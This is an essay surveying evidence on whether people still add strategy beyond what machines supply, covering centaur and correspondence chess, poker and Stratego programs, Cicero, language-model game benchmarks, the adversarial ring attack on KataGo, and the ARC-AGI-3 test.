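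Kasparov offered no recent results to support this. In the same conversation, he said the world champion would have less than a 50% chance of winning even one of ten games against a computer. A person that much weaker than the engine might still be a useful partner, but would have to know which of its moves to doubt.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued that the advantage of human-computer teams, or centaurs, was bound to be temporary because there was no reason to expect engines to stop improving. Branwen's comments, reposted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. Branwen thought the era in chess would have been shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue, and called it irresponsible to present such teams as a lasting answer to unemployment caused by technology.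 When a reader objected that lessons from games with complete information and limited options don't carry over to all human work, Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have written books drawing those lessons.

Stronger engines leave less for a person to correct, so the argument about improvement is persuasive as a forecast. But it doesn't establish when people stopped helping, or that they have. That requires evidence, and Branwen's dates are estimates rather than the results of matches between teams and engines.

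### Can a person always copy the engine?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that in chess pure AI already beats any attempt to improve on it by adding a person. In the comments under his *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, a reader argued that a team can never be worse than its engine, because the person could just play whatever the engine recommends. Aaronson agreed that copying would give an equal result and said that his claim was about doing better.

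Branwen answered that even a person who copies every move from an engine such as Stockfish is slightly weaker than the engine, because centaur players have lost games by clicking on the wrong square.

Slips matter more as the rest of the play becomes more accurate. Suppose each player miscopies one move in 5,000 and every slip loses the game. If games last 40 moves a side, one of the players will slip in about 1.6% of them. These slips would hardly matter if half of all games had a winner, but they would account for most of the wins in top correspondence chess, where about 98% of games in many events are drawn.

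The copying argument also shows, at most, that adding a person need not make the side weaker. Someone who copies every engine move contributes no strategy, so the delegation claim holds only if people sometimes depart from the engine's choice and are right to do so.

Another commenter, Joseph Conlon, argued that such people exist. If correspondence players gained nothing by using their own judgement, he reasoned, the best method would be to play the computer's first choice every time, and he thought it clearly wasn't. He gave the example of positions where Stockfish and Leela disagree. He would trust Stockfish, which searches far more positions, in open positions that depend on the next ten moves of tactics, and Leela in closed positions, where the pawns are locked together and plans take longer. He also said that engines' evaluations of certain openings, such as the King's Indian Defence,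 are known to be unreliable because the strategic features lie further ahead than the engines search.

This is a more precise account than "strategy" of what a strong player might add. The player recognises the type of position and knows which engine tends to misjudge it. But Conlon gave no game in which this had decided the result. When Aaronson asked for natural positions in which a grandmaster with AlphaZero could beat AlphaZero alone, Conlon pointed out that AlphaZero isn't public and talked about Leela instead.

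### Edwards's plan against Osipov

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), the American correspondence player Jon Edwards describes two earlier wins that he credits to research beyond what engines could find.

In the first game, against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, a well-known opening book recommended that White castle, and the engines of the time also favoured castling because it left White a pawn ahead. But Black could then block the dark squares and hold a fortress-like draw. Edwards found a different rook move that led to an endgame he judged winning, and he won on move 77. In the second game, from 2017, his new idea was a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece at low search depth. A bishop sacrifice several moves later showed that it worked. Edwards calls this move "human inspired and computer confirmed".

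Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov, in the world championship final that began in 2020, is a better test of long-range planning. Edwards chose an opening that would let him manoeuvre for a long time behind a fixed arrangement of pawns. By move 27 he had a plan to force one of Black's own pawns down the board, in four steps:

1. Threaten to advance White's b-pawn, so that Black pushes the a-pawn from a5 to a4.
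2. Make Black push the b-pawn from b6 to b5.
3. Make Black push it again, to b4.
4. Make Black push it once more, to b3.

White would then line up both rooks on the other side of the board and, Edwards believed, overwhelm Black's position.

The first step took two moves. The second took Edwards 37 moves of shuffling his pieces, until Black pushed the pawn on move 71. Edwards thought he could force the third step too, but not before the fifty-move rule made the game a draw. He tried another plan, but Osipov held the draw on move 119.

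A plan that runs for a hundred moves or more and is built around goals instead of particular moves is certainly strategy in the ordinary sense, and Edwards says it lay beyond the search horizon of the computers of the time. But the evidence that it would have won is his own judgement of a position that never arose. Under the fifty-move rule, a plan that takes longer than the rule allows doesn't win, so an engine that evaluated the position as a draw would have been right, even if it had not detected Edwards's plan.

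Edwards went on to win the final, the 32nd world correspondence championship, with a score of +2 (two more wins than losses). He compares this with Hans Berliner's +12 in the 5th championship and his own +9 in a 1996 invitational, when engines were too weak to have much influence. One of his wins in the final came from a clerical error, which accounted for half of his margin. Branwen's copying errors had thus become important at the very top of the game.

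Edwards is not optimistic about the future either. When he ran his old games through neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He thinks people's main remaining hope may be to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres in fixed structures, as he tried to do against Osipov.

### What do all these draws mean?

The 34th final began in December 2024. In August 2026, Tani told the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) that 54% of the final's games had finished, all in draws (*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

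The final's unfinished games may still produce a win or two, because a player with winning chances has a reason to continue and a losing player can delay the end. In the federation's rules, very slow play in a clearly lost position is called the "Dead Man's Defense". But the same pattern appears elsewhere. ICCF's *BdF-75 /SF 2* table, from one section of a tournament for the German federation's 75th anniversary, lists eleven players who drew every game with each other and tied for first place. The only win any of them had was against an opponent who ran out of time.

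This could mean that people no longer add anything, because everyone can use much the same engines, the engines hardly ever lose, and the players relay the engines' moves. Alternatively, some people may still find better plans, but the opponent's engine defends so well that a better position is no longer enough to win. Edwards's game against Osipov could be an example. Most strong players believe that chess is a draw with best play, and if they are right, even a perfect strategist couldn't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes.

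The draws alone don't show which of these readings is right. As in León, every game has a person on both sides, so the results show how much the players differ from each other, not how much they add to their engines. The table would look the same whether they all added nothing or all added the same amount.

The results do show that differences between the players can now have very little effect on scores. In an event with 98% draws, even a player good enough to win every decisive game they played would score 51%, which corresponds to a lead of about 7 Elo points.

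The second reading therefore gives the delegation claim less support than it may seem to. If a person's plans improve positions but almost never change results, a side would lose very little in competition by leaving the person out. The claim would have stronger support if a team beat the same engine playing alone, with the same hardware and time, from positions that are not easy to draw. Neither León nor correspondence chess provides that comparison, and in the freestyle events, hardware and time differed between sides.

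### New ways to score a draw

Correspondence chess players have practical reasons to distinguish one draw from another. Under the ICCF (2026) rules, ties in ordinary tournaments are broken first by counting wins, which doesn't help when nobody has won a game. Organisers are now trying alternatives, some of which might also show differences in skill that ordinary scoring misses.

Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposed scoring draws by the material left on the board. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and an equal draw scores 2–2. This is not a general federation rule, but Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, announced a test of it as a tiebreak in a single tournament on the federation's server. The tournament had 13 strong players and 78 games starting in November 2025, and Nickel expected the first results to take months.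 ChessBase (2024) reported that an earlier trial, a 2024 online match between the grandmasters Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland, produced wins and equal draws but no 3–1 draws.

If the same players kept earning 3–1 draws against opponents with equally good engines and hardware, that would be a sign that they were adding something to the engines' play. But material is a crude measure of who played better. A reader of Nickel's announcement objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and that players would avoid sacrifices. Sacrifices are one of the clearest forms of long-range planning in chess.

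The ICCF rules also let organisers use a "prediction criterion". During a set range of moves, each player must submit at least one guess at the opponent's next move, along with a reply to it. A correct guess earns a point, and in a drawn game the better predictor gets the tiebreak point, or Black does if the two are level. The Janko Bohak Memorial used this system, according to the German federation's news list, *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (BdF, 2025). It will probably separate the players, but a good way to predict an opponent who usually follows an engine is to run the same engine, so the score may be a poor measure of strategy.

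A third experiment changes the starting position. In a forum thread, Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), one contributor describes a new high-level correspondence event with openings in the style of TCEC, an engine championship that uses preset and often lopsided openings to avoid endless draws. Harvey Williamson, who was playing in the event, was pleased that almost none of its games would be draws. Changing the openings deals with the problem more directly than new scoring, because it gives a better plan or a better defence a chance to change the result. It still wouldn't separate the player's contribution from the engine's unless some engines also entered alone.

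So far, the draws have not driven people away from the championship. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary round rose by almost 23% in 2026, although the number of players in the federation's title-norm tournaments had fallen by about 8% the year before.

In correspondence chess, people also keep one kind of strategy, which is choosing what players aim for. Engines can find the moves, but members of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) vote on what earns a point, how to break a tie and whether players may use engines at all. So far they have kept engines. Every rated event must allow them, and when the rules committee discussed a separate division without them, the idea did not win a majority, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

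## Can computers plan against opponents who hide, bluff or negotiate?

Chess players can see every piece on the board, but not their opponent's plans. Poker players hide their cards, Stratego players hide the rank of every piece, and Diplomacy players make promises they may not keep. Strategy in these games is largely choice under uncertainty, and the success of chess engines does not show whether computers can do this well.

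### Why a good player must sometimes bluff

An engine can value a chess position without knowing what else the players might have done on the way there, but it can't value a poker position this way. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 in the pot and one bet left. Ann is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and can bet $100 or not. Ben has a middling hand and can call the bet or fold. How much is a bet with the worthless hand worth to Ann?

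If Ann bets only with unbeatable hands, Ben should fold to every bet, and a bluff would win $100. If Ann bets with every worthless hand as well, Ben should always call, and a bluff would lose $100. The value of the bluff therefore depends on what Ben believes about Ann's habits, and searching further ahead from this position cannot determine that value. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem: the value of a decision depends on how the players act afterwards, but also on how they acted before and how they would have acted with different hidden information.

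Ann's best course is to bluff at a rate that leaves Ben with no good reply. Let p be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. Ben gains $200 by calling a bluff and loses $100 by calling a strong hand, so on average a call earns

200p − 100(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 1/3, so Ann should make one bluff for every two bets with a strong hand, which here means betting with half of the worthless hands. Ben should call half the time, because a bluff then wins $100 as often as it loses $100. Ann also has to choose the bluffs at random, because if they followed a pattern, Ben could learn it and call only the bluffs.

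The two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can win on average against a player who follows an equilibrium strategy, as long as the players take each seat equally often. However, equilibrium play is not designed to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each throw a third of the time, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

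### Regret matching

Ann's problem is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, programs can find an equilibrium by practising, and regret matching is one of the simplest ways to do it:

1. After each round, work out what every action would have scored against the opponent's actual move, and subtract the score the program actually got. The difference is the regret for that action.
2. Add the regrets to a running total for each action.
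3. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.

In symbols, if R(a) is the total regret for action a, its next probability is

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / (the sum of max(R, 0) over all actions)

In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the program plays scissors against rock and scores −1. Rock would have scored 1 point more and paper 2 points more, so the regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The program chooses its next move in proportion to these regrets, playing rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. If it then plays paper and meets scissors, rock's total regret rises by 2 and scissors' by 1. The totals become 3 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, and the probabilities become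 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

As two copies of the program keep playing each other, their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Neither copy could then have done much better by always making the same throw, which is nearly the definition of equilibrium. The probabilities of each throw may keep swinging from round to round, so the program averages them over all rounds, and the average approaches one third for each throw.

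Poker programs extend this idea with counterfactual regret minimisation. For every situation a player can distinguish, such as holding two kings and facing a raise, the program keeps running totals of how much better each action would have done. It calculates these by working through the possible deals and bets, giving more weight to situations that the cards and the opponent's play make likely. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes this family of methods as the basis of the most successful programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. That game has more than 10¹⁶⁴ possible positions, so programs group similar hands and bets, or look only a limited distance ahead and recalculate during the hand.

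Even with such shortcuts, the program Libratus needed over 15 million core-hours, equal to about 1,700 years on a single processor core. In January 2017 it beat four professionals, one against one, across 120,000 hands, as Fortune (2019) reported. It won by about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. It needed no separate rules for bluffing, because it chose bluffs by the same calculation as every other bet.

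### Pluribus at a table of six

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose money, because the others can change their play in ways that together hurt that player. Brown and Sandholm faced this problem with Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, which they describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Pluribus looks several moves ahead and allows for different strategies the other players might adopt, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*.

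In the main test in 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million. It won about $480, or 4.8 big blinds, per 100 hands. Brown told Science News that elite professionals aim to beat weaker players by roughly this amount. Carnegie Mellon University reported that in a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost.

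Ten thousand hands is a small sample in a game with so much luck, even though the researchers corrected for some of it. The result is still notable because Pluribus beat experts at a full table using a strategy learned largely by self-play, with no theoretical guarantee that it would work.

### Stratego and forty hidden pieces

A Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 possible pairs of cards. In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, which it can do in more than 10³³ ways. The players then take turns moving a piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both ranks and remove at least one of the two from the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. Sokota and colleagues explain that the methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego.

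DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues trained its neural network by self-play to arrange the pieces and choose the moves (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In such games, simple self-play can cycle between strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches to paper to beat rock and then loses to scissors. DeepNash's training penalised large departures from a reference strategy, which made the learning settle, and then moved the reference and repeated the process. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website. That put it third in the site's rankings, and it won nearly every game against earlier programs, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

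Third place on a website left the best human players ahead. Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, overtook them in 2025, and it cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It also learns by self-play, but it has a second network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. To choose a move, Ataraxos

1. generates many possible sets of hidden pieces, favouring those that fit the opponent's play so far;
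2. plays out the candidate moves against each set and scores the positions they lead to;
3. shifts some probability towards the moves that scored well, and picks its move from the adjusted probabilities.

The last step keeps some randomness in the program's play, so an opponent can't work out from each move which piece made it.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom the researchers call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two were equally good, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This calculation assumes the games were independent. They were not, because Niemeijer could study the program and adapt, but that should have favoured him. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt in return, and he earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos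 also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

This is strong evidence against the delegation claim for choice under uncertainty. Ataraxos chose each move as well as the initial layout, which affects the whole game. Niemeijer had time between games to look for flaws in its strategy but found none serious enough to change the result. A program using the same techniques beat three leading players at Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, over four series of 50 games.

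### Did AlphaStar win by strategy or by speed?

Unlike Stratego, the video game StarCraft II is played in real time, so players cannot stop to think about a move. Each player gathers resources, builds bases and directs an army, and sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. A player who invests in the economy will be stronger later but may lose to an early attack, so players need to scout their opponents and guess their plans.

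In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0. Critics objected that it had won through speed and precision. AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than the professionals on average, but in battles it acted in short bursts faster than any person could. It also received data on every visible unit at once, whereas a person has to move the camera around the map. Such exact control can let an army beat a larger one without a better plan. Komincz won a later exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera.

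The objection is a good one for the January matches, because their results don't separate skill in planning from skill in control. DeepMind's next version of AlphaStar had a camera-like view and a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online, it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three factions, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaStar as having rivalled top professionals. Speed alone is a poor explanation for these later results, but precision may still have helped, because 22 actions with no wasted clicks achieve more than a person's 22. AlphaStar also did not show that it could beat the very best players under these limits.

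Generals.io, a simpler real-time war game with a hidden map, makes a fairer comparison because its rules limit each player to two moves a second. A program can still react faster than a person, but it cannot win by issuing far more commands. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it led all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

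### Cicero's planner and its messages

The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They talk in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and no agreement is binding. Players can rarely make progress alone, so they have to persuade rivals to cooperate and judge when those rivals will stop.

Meta's program Cicero (2022) divided this work between two modules. The planning module predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, then looked for good moves in response. It kept its predictions close to the way people play, because a program trained only against itself can learn ways of playing that human allies don't share or understand. It then passed its planned moves, and the moves to seek from the other player, to the language module, which wrote a message to match. Filters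 removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This result reflects the planner and the language module together, so it does not show how persuasive the messages were. Meta's researchers had also entered related planning programs in a 200-game tournament without messages, and one of the programs finished first. Much of Cicero's strength therefore probably came from the planner, while the language module let it coordinate with people.

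### General language models in 2026

General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series, learn mainly from text. They play a game by reading a description of the position and writing a move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro chess ratings of 2071 and 2201, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. At that gap, Gemini would score about 5% against the grandmaster, who would have little chance against Stockfish.

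Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2697 and can explain its moves. But much of its chess knowledge comes from a specialised program, as Cicero's plans did, because it joins a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela. *CHSM8* (2026) rated QUEEN at only 2354 over 200 games, on a scale based on Stockfish, so how it compares with grandmasters depends on the scale.

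Newer models have come out since Bhaskar and colleagues' test. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Plomecka, Yan and colleagues ranked 39 language models over 147,015 matches in ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall, 197 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best models now probably play better chess than Bhaskar and colleagues' ratings suggest. But the models played only each other, so the ranking does not show how they would do against people.

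A model's skill at one game did not reliably predict its skill at another. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' earlier tournament, Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands but came fourth at chess. Plomecka and colleagues found a similar split between two models with almost equal overall ratings. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every board game except chess, but lost to it at poker by 118 matches to 82.

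In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models each play 5,000 hands of poker against GTO Wizard AI, their company's specialised program, which approximates equilibrium play. Li and colleagues later tested newer models against it, with and without written guidance from expert players. The results below are in big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
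|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert guidance | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Folding at every chance | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4 would have done better by folding every hand, whereas GPT-5.5 loses at about the rate at which the four professionals lost to Libratus. The comparison is rough because the winning programs differ, and GTO Wizard AI is probably stronger than Libratus. It also makes the models look better than they are, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues distinguish choosing a bad action from choosing a reasonable action too often or too rarely, and their test penalises only the first. Language models often make the second kind of mistake. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the shared cards only with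 its very best hands, so an opponent could tell from a re-raise that it held one of them. A professional who noticed this could win more than the table suggests.

Some errors are more basic, such as GPT-5.3 misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes models whose actions don't match their reasoning.

The expert guidance cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half. At each decision, a rule-based program selects relevant advice from a library written by human experts, and the model chooses among the actions the advice allows. The experts had learned from poker solvers, so the strategy came partly from machines, even though the setup looks like the delegation claim in practice, with people supplying the strategy and a machine applying it. The combination still loses to a program that worked out its strategy through self-play.

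GPT-6 Astra led Plomecka and colleagues' poker ranking in October 2026, but by only 27 points over GPT-5.5, which corresponds to winning about 54% of their matches. Such a small lead gives little reason to think that GPT-6 Astra has caught up with the specialised programs.

Evidence on negotiation is thinner. Neither Diplomacy nor Civilization, a long game of building and running an empire, is among the ten games in that ranking. *Compiled Agency* (2026) has coding agents develop programs that play Civilization and StarCraft II. The closest large test of bluffing in conversation is Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to talk six other players into voting out the wrong people. Gemini 3 Pro came top over about 31,500 games in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tournament, but every player was a language model, so the tournament didn't test how well these models deceive people or notice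 when people deceive them.

### What the games supply

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf to its tests because people rarely make real decisions with the perfect information that chess players have. Hidden information makes a game more like real life, but the game still provides several things that real life does not.

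Games have set rules, which the organisers can change if they work badly. Under the standard Werewolf rules, the villagers won 73% of trial games between copies of one model. A player with the power to check identities could announce themselves at once, and another could protect them every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues banned the repeated protection and made other changes, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%. Real negotiations have no organiser to adjust the rules, and the other side may do something that no rule anticipated.

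Games also allow almost unlimited practice. The simulator for Generals.io runs over 40 million steps a second on one graphics processor, so one second of computing covers more than seven months of play at normal speed. Losing does no harm, and everything hidden during a game can be used for training afterwards. Sokota and colleagues therefore claim only that their methods should suit strategic problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

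Finally, a game has a clear score, but even poker players can have different aims. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the models to maximise their expected winnings. They reasoned that, without this instruction, a model might sensibly play safe to protect its money, or play to entertain. The organisers had to rule out these aims, which human players might also have, to judge which model played best.

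## How much does mastery of one game show about judgement elsewhere?

Sceptics argue that machines win at games because games have fixed rules, a clear score and practice that is easy to repeat, not because the machines have any general skill at strategy. Those conditions are rare outside games. If the sceptics are right, a program could be superb at planning far ahead in Go, or at choosing under uncertainty in poker, and still be useless at planning a business or judging a wet road.

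*Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* points out that IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and then failed in medicine. Its publisher, Mind Matters, is an advocacy outlet for "human exceptionalism", but the article quotes two AI researchers who were making a similar point in 2018. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington called games "a very, very unusual thing", and Noam Brown, then a doctoral student, said that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. Brown later helped build the poker program Pluribus, so hidden information alone is no longer a barrier for machines, and the argument that skill at games doesn't carry over now depends on the other differences between games and life.

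### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), a book about when experience improves intuition, the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives prompt and accurate feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is late, missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The doctor made his predictions after feeling each patient's tongue. Many patients fell ill a week or two later because he was spreading the disease on his fingers, but he became more confident in his predictions with every new case.

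Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, as in chess, where players practise and compete on the same board under the same rules. A manager sees how the people they hire perform but never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, so experience can mislead the manager for decades.

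The journalist David Epstein brought these terms to a wide audience in *Range* (2019). He argued that early specialisation works well in kind environments such as chess and golf, while breadth is more useful in wicked ones. He also used freestyle chess to support a version of the delegation claim. Epstein quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, who compared AI systems to savants that need stable structures and narrow worlds. Marcus thought people might soon have little to add in such worlds but would keep their advantage on open-ended problems.

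Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked environments explains a lot about where machines succeeded first. Poker is kind in his sense even though the cards are hidden, because a program can play billions of hands and check every hidden card afterwards. But the claim that people do better than machines in wicked environments needs separate evidence. Hogarth showed that experience teaches people poorly in such environments, as it did the typhoid doctor. Machines may learn badly there too, so the delegation claim has no support until someone compares the two.

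Newman (2025), a software entrepreneur, argues in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that a machine's win at chess partly shows that people are not very good at chess. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because evolution never prepared people for multiplication, not because it is hard. Newman puts chess somewhere between multiplication and the tasks that suit people, since it rewards both pattern recognition, which people do fairly well, and the exploration of thousands of lines, which they don't. On this view, a machine's win does not show that chess is uniquely suited to machines, and other activities may turn out to be similar once someone finds an unhuman way of doing them.

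François Chollet, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a single task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying almost unlimited practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would be evenly matched, but Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent. AlphaZero resembles the second player, since it needed millions of games against itself to master each game.

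### The ring that beats KataGo

If a program's skill depends on its practice, it may fail when the situation differs from anything it practised, even within the same game. The best evidence comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program built on methods like AlphaZero's, plays well above the level of any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it. The attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn in return, and came to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

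The attacker does not play Go well. In its best-known attack, it lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo keeps playing as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses so many stones that the game is over. The same attack works against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker was not trained against, so the cause is probably not a bug specific to KataGo.

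Wang and colleagues found that human experts could also learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help during the game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games this way, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. But people had played against superhuman Go programs for years without discovering the weakness, and it took another program to find it.

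KataGo plans a whole game better than any professional, yet it misjudges a capture that a good amateur can see coming. This flaw does not fit the usual division of labour between people and machines, because whether a group of stones can be captured is a tactical question, and machines are supposed to be reliable at tactics.

It has also proved hard to repair. KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training, and the weakness persisted. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

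- training on positions that people had constructed to show the trick
- repeated rounds in which they trained a new attacker and then retrained the program against it
- replacing the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a transformer, the type behind most language models

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped new attackers trained against the repaired program. These attackers won roughly 80% to 90% of their games, mostly with further variations on the ring. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular examples but not the general rule that a ring can be captured.

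Hogarth's later definition helps to explain this, because it calls an environment wicked when the setting in which a skill is learned doesn't match the setting in which it is used. Go is about as kind as an environment can be, but it can become wicked if the opponent plays strangely enough. Opponents in self-play rarely build these rings, so a program that meets someone who does is playing in a different setting from the one it learned in.

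Human experts also have blind spots, as AlphaGo's 37th move and the grandmasters' first attempts at AlphaZero's puzzles showed. Nobody knows whether a leading professional could be beaten 97% of the time through one weakness, because the same experiment would need a professional who played millions of games against the attacker and learned nothing from them. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would look out for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo does not learn between games and can lose the same way again. In a long match, a person's ability to correct a mistake after one example could matter more than having fewer weaknesses to begin with.

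### Learning a game without instructions

General AI models can now learn from a handful of examples too. The best evidence comes from a test that Chollet helped to design, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded. The test consists of short computer games that nobody outside the foundation has seen, apart from a public demonstration set.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to get there. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

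The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. For each level a model completes, its score is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model took. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they carry weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that finished only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as people on each, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%.

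Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them could finish. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people had a single attempt and received the same information as the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average person scored only 48% on the public games.

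When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, several models were close to the maximum, although their scores depended heavily on the setup. The table combines ARC Prize's results with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
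|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. These models write out private reasoning before they answer. The standard setup discards this reasoning after every move and passes on only the notes the model put in its reply. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the model could also no longer see its earliest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth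 as much text.

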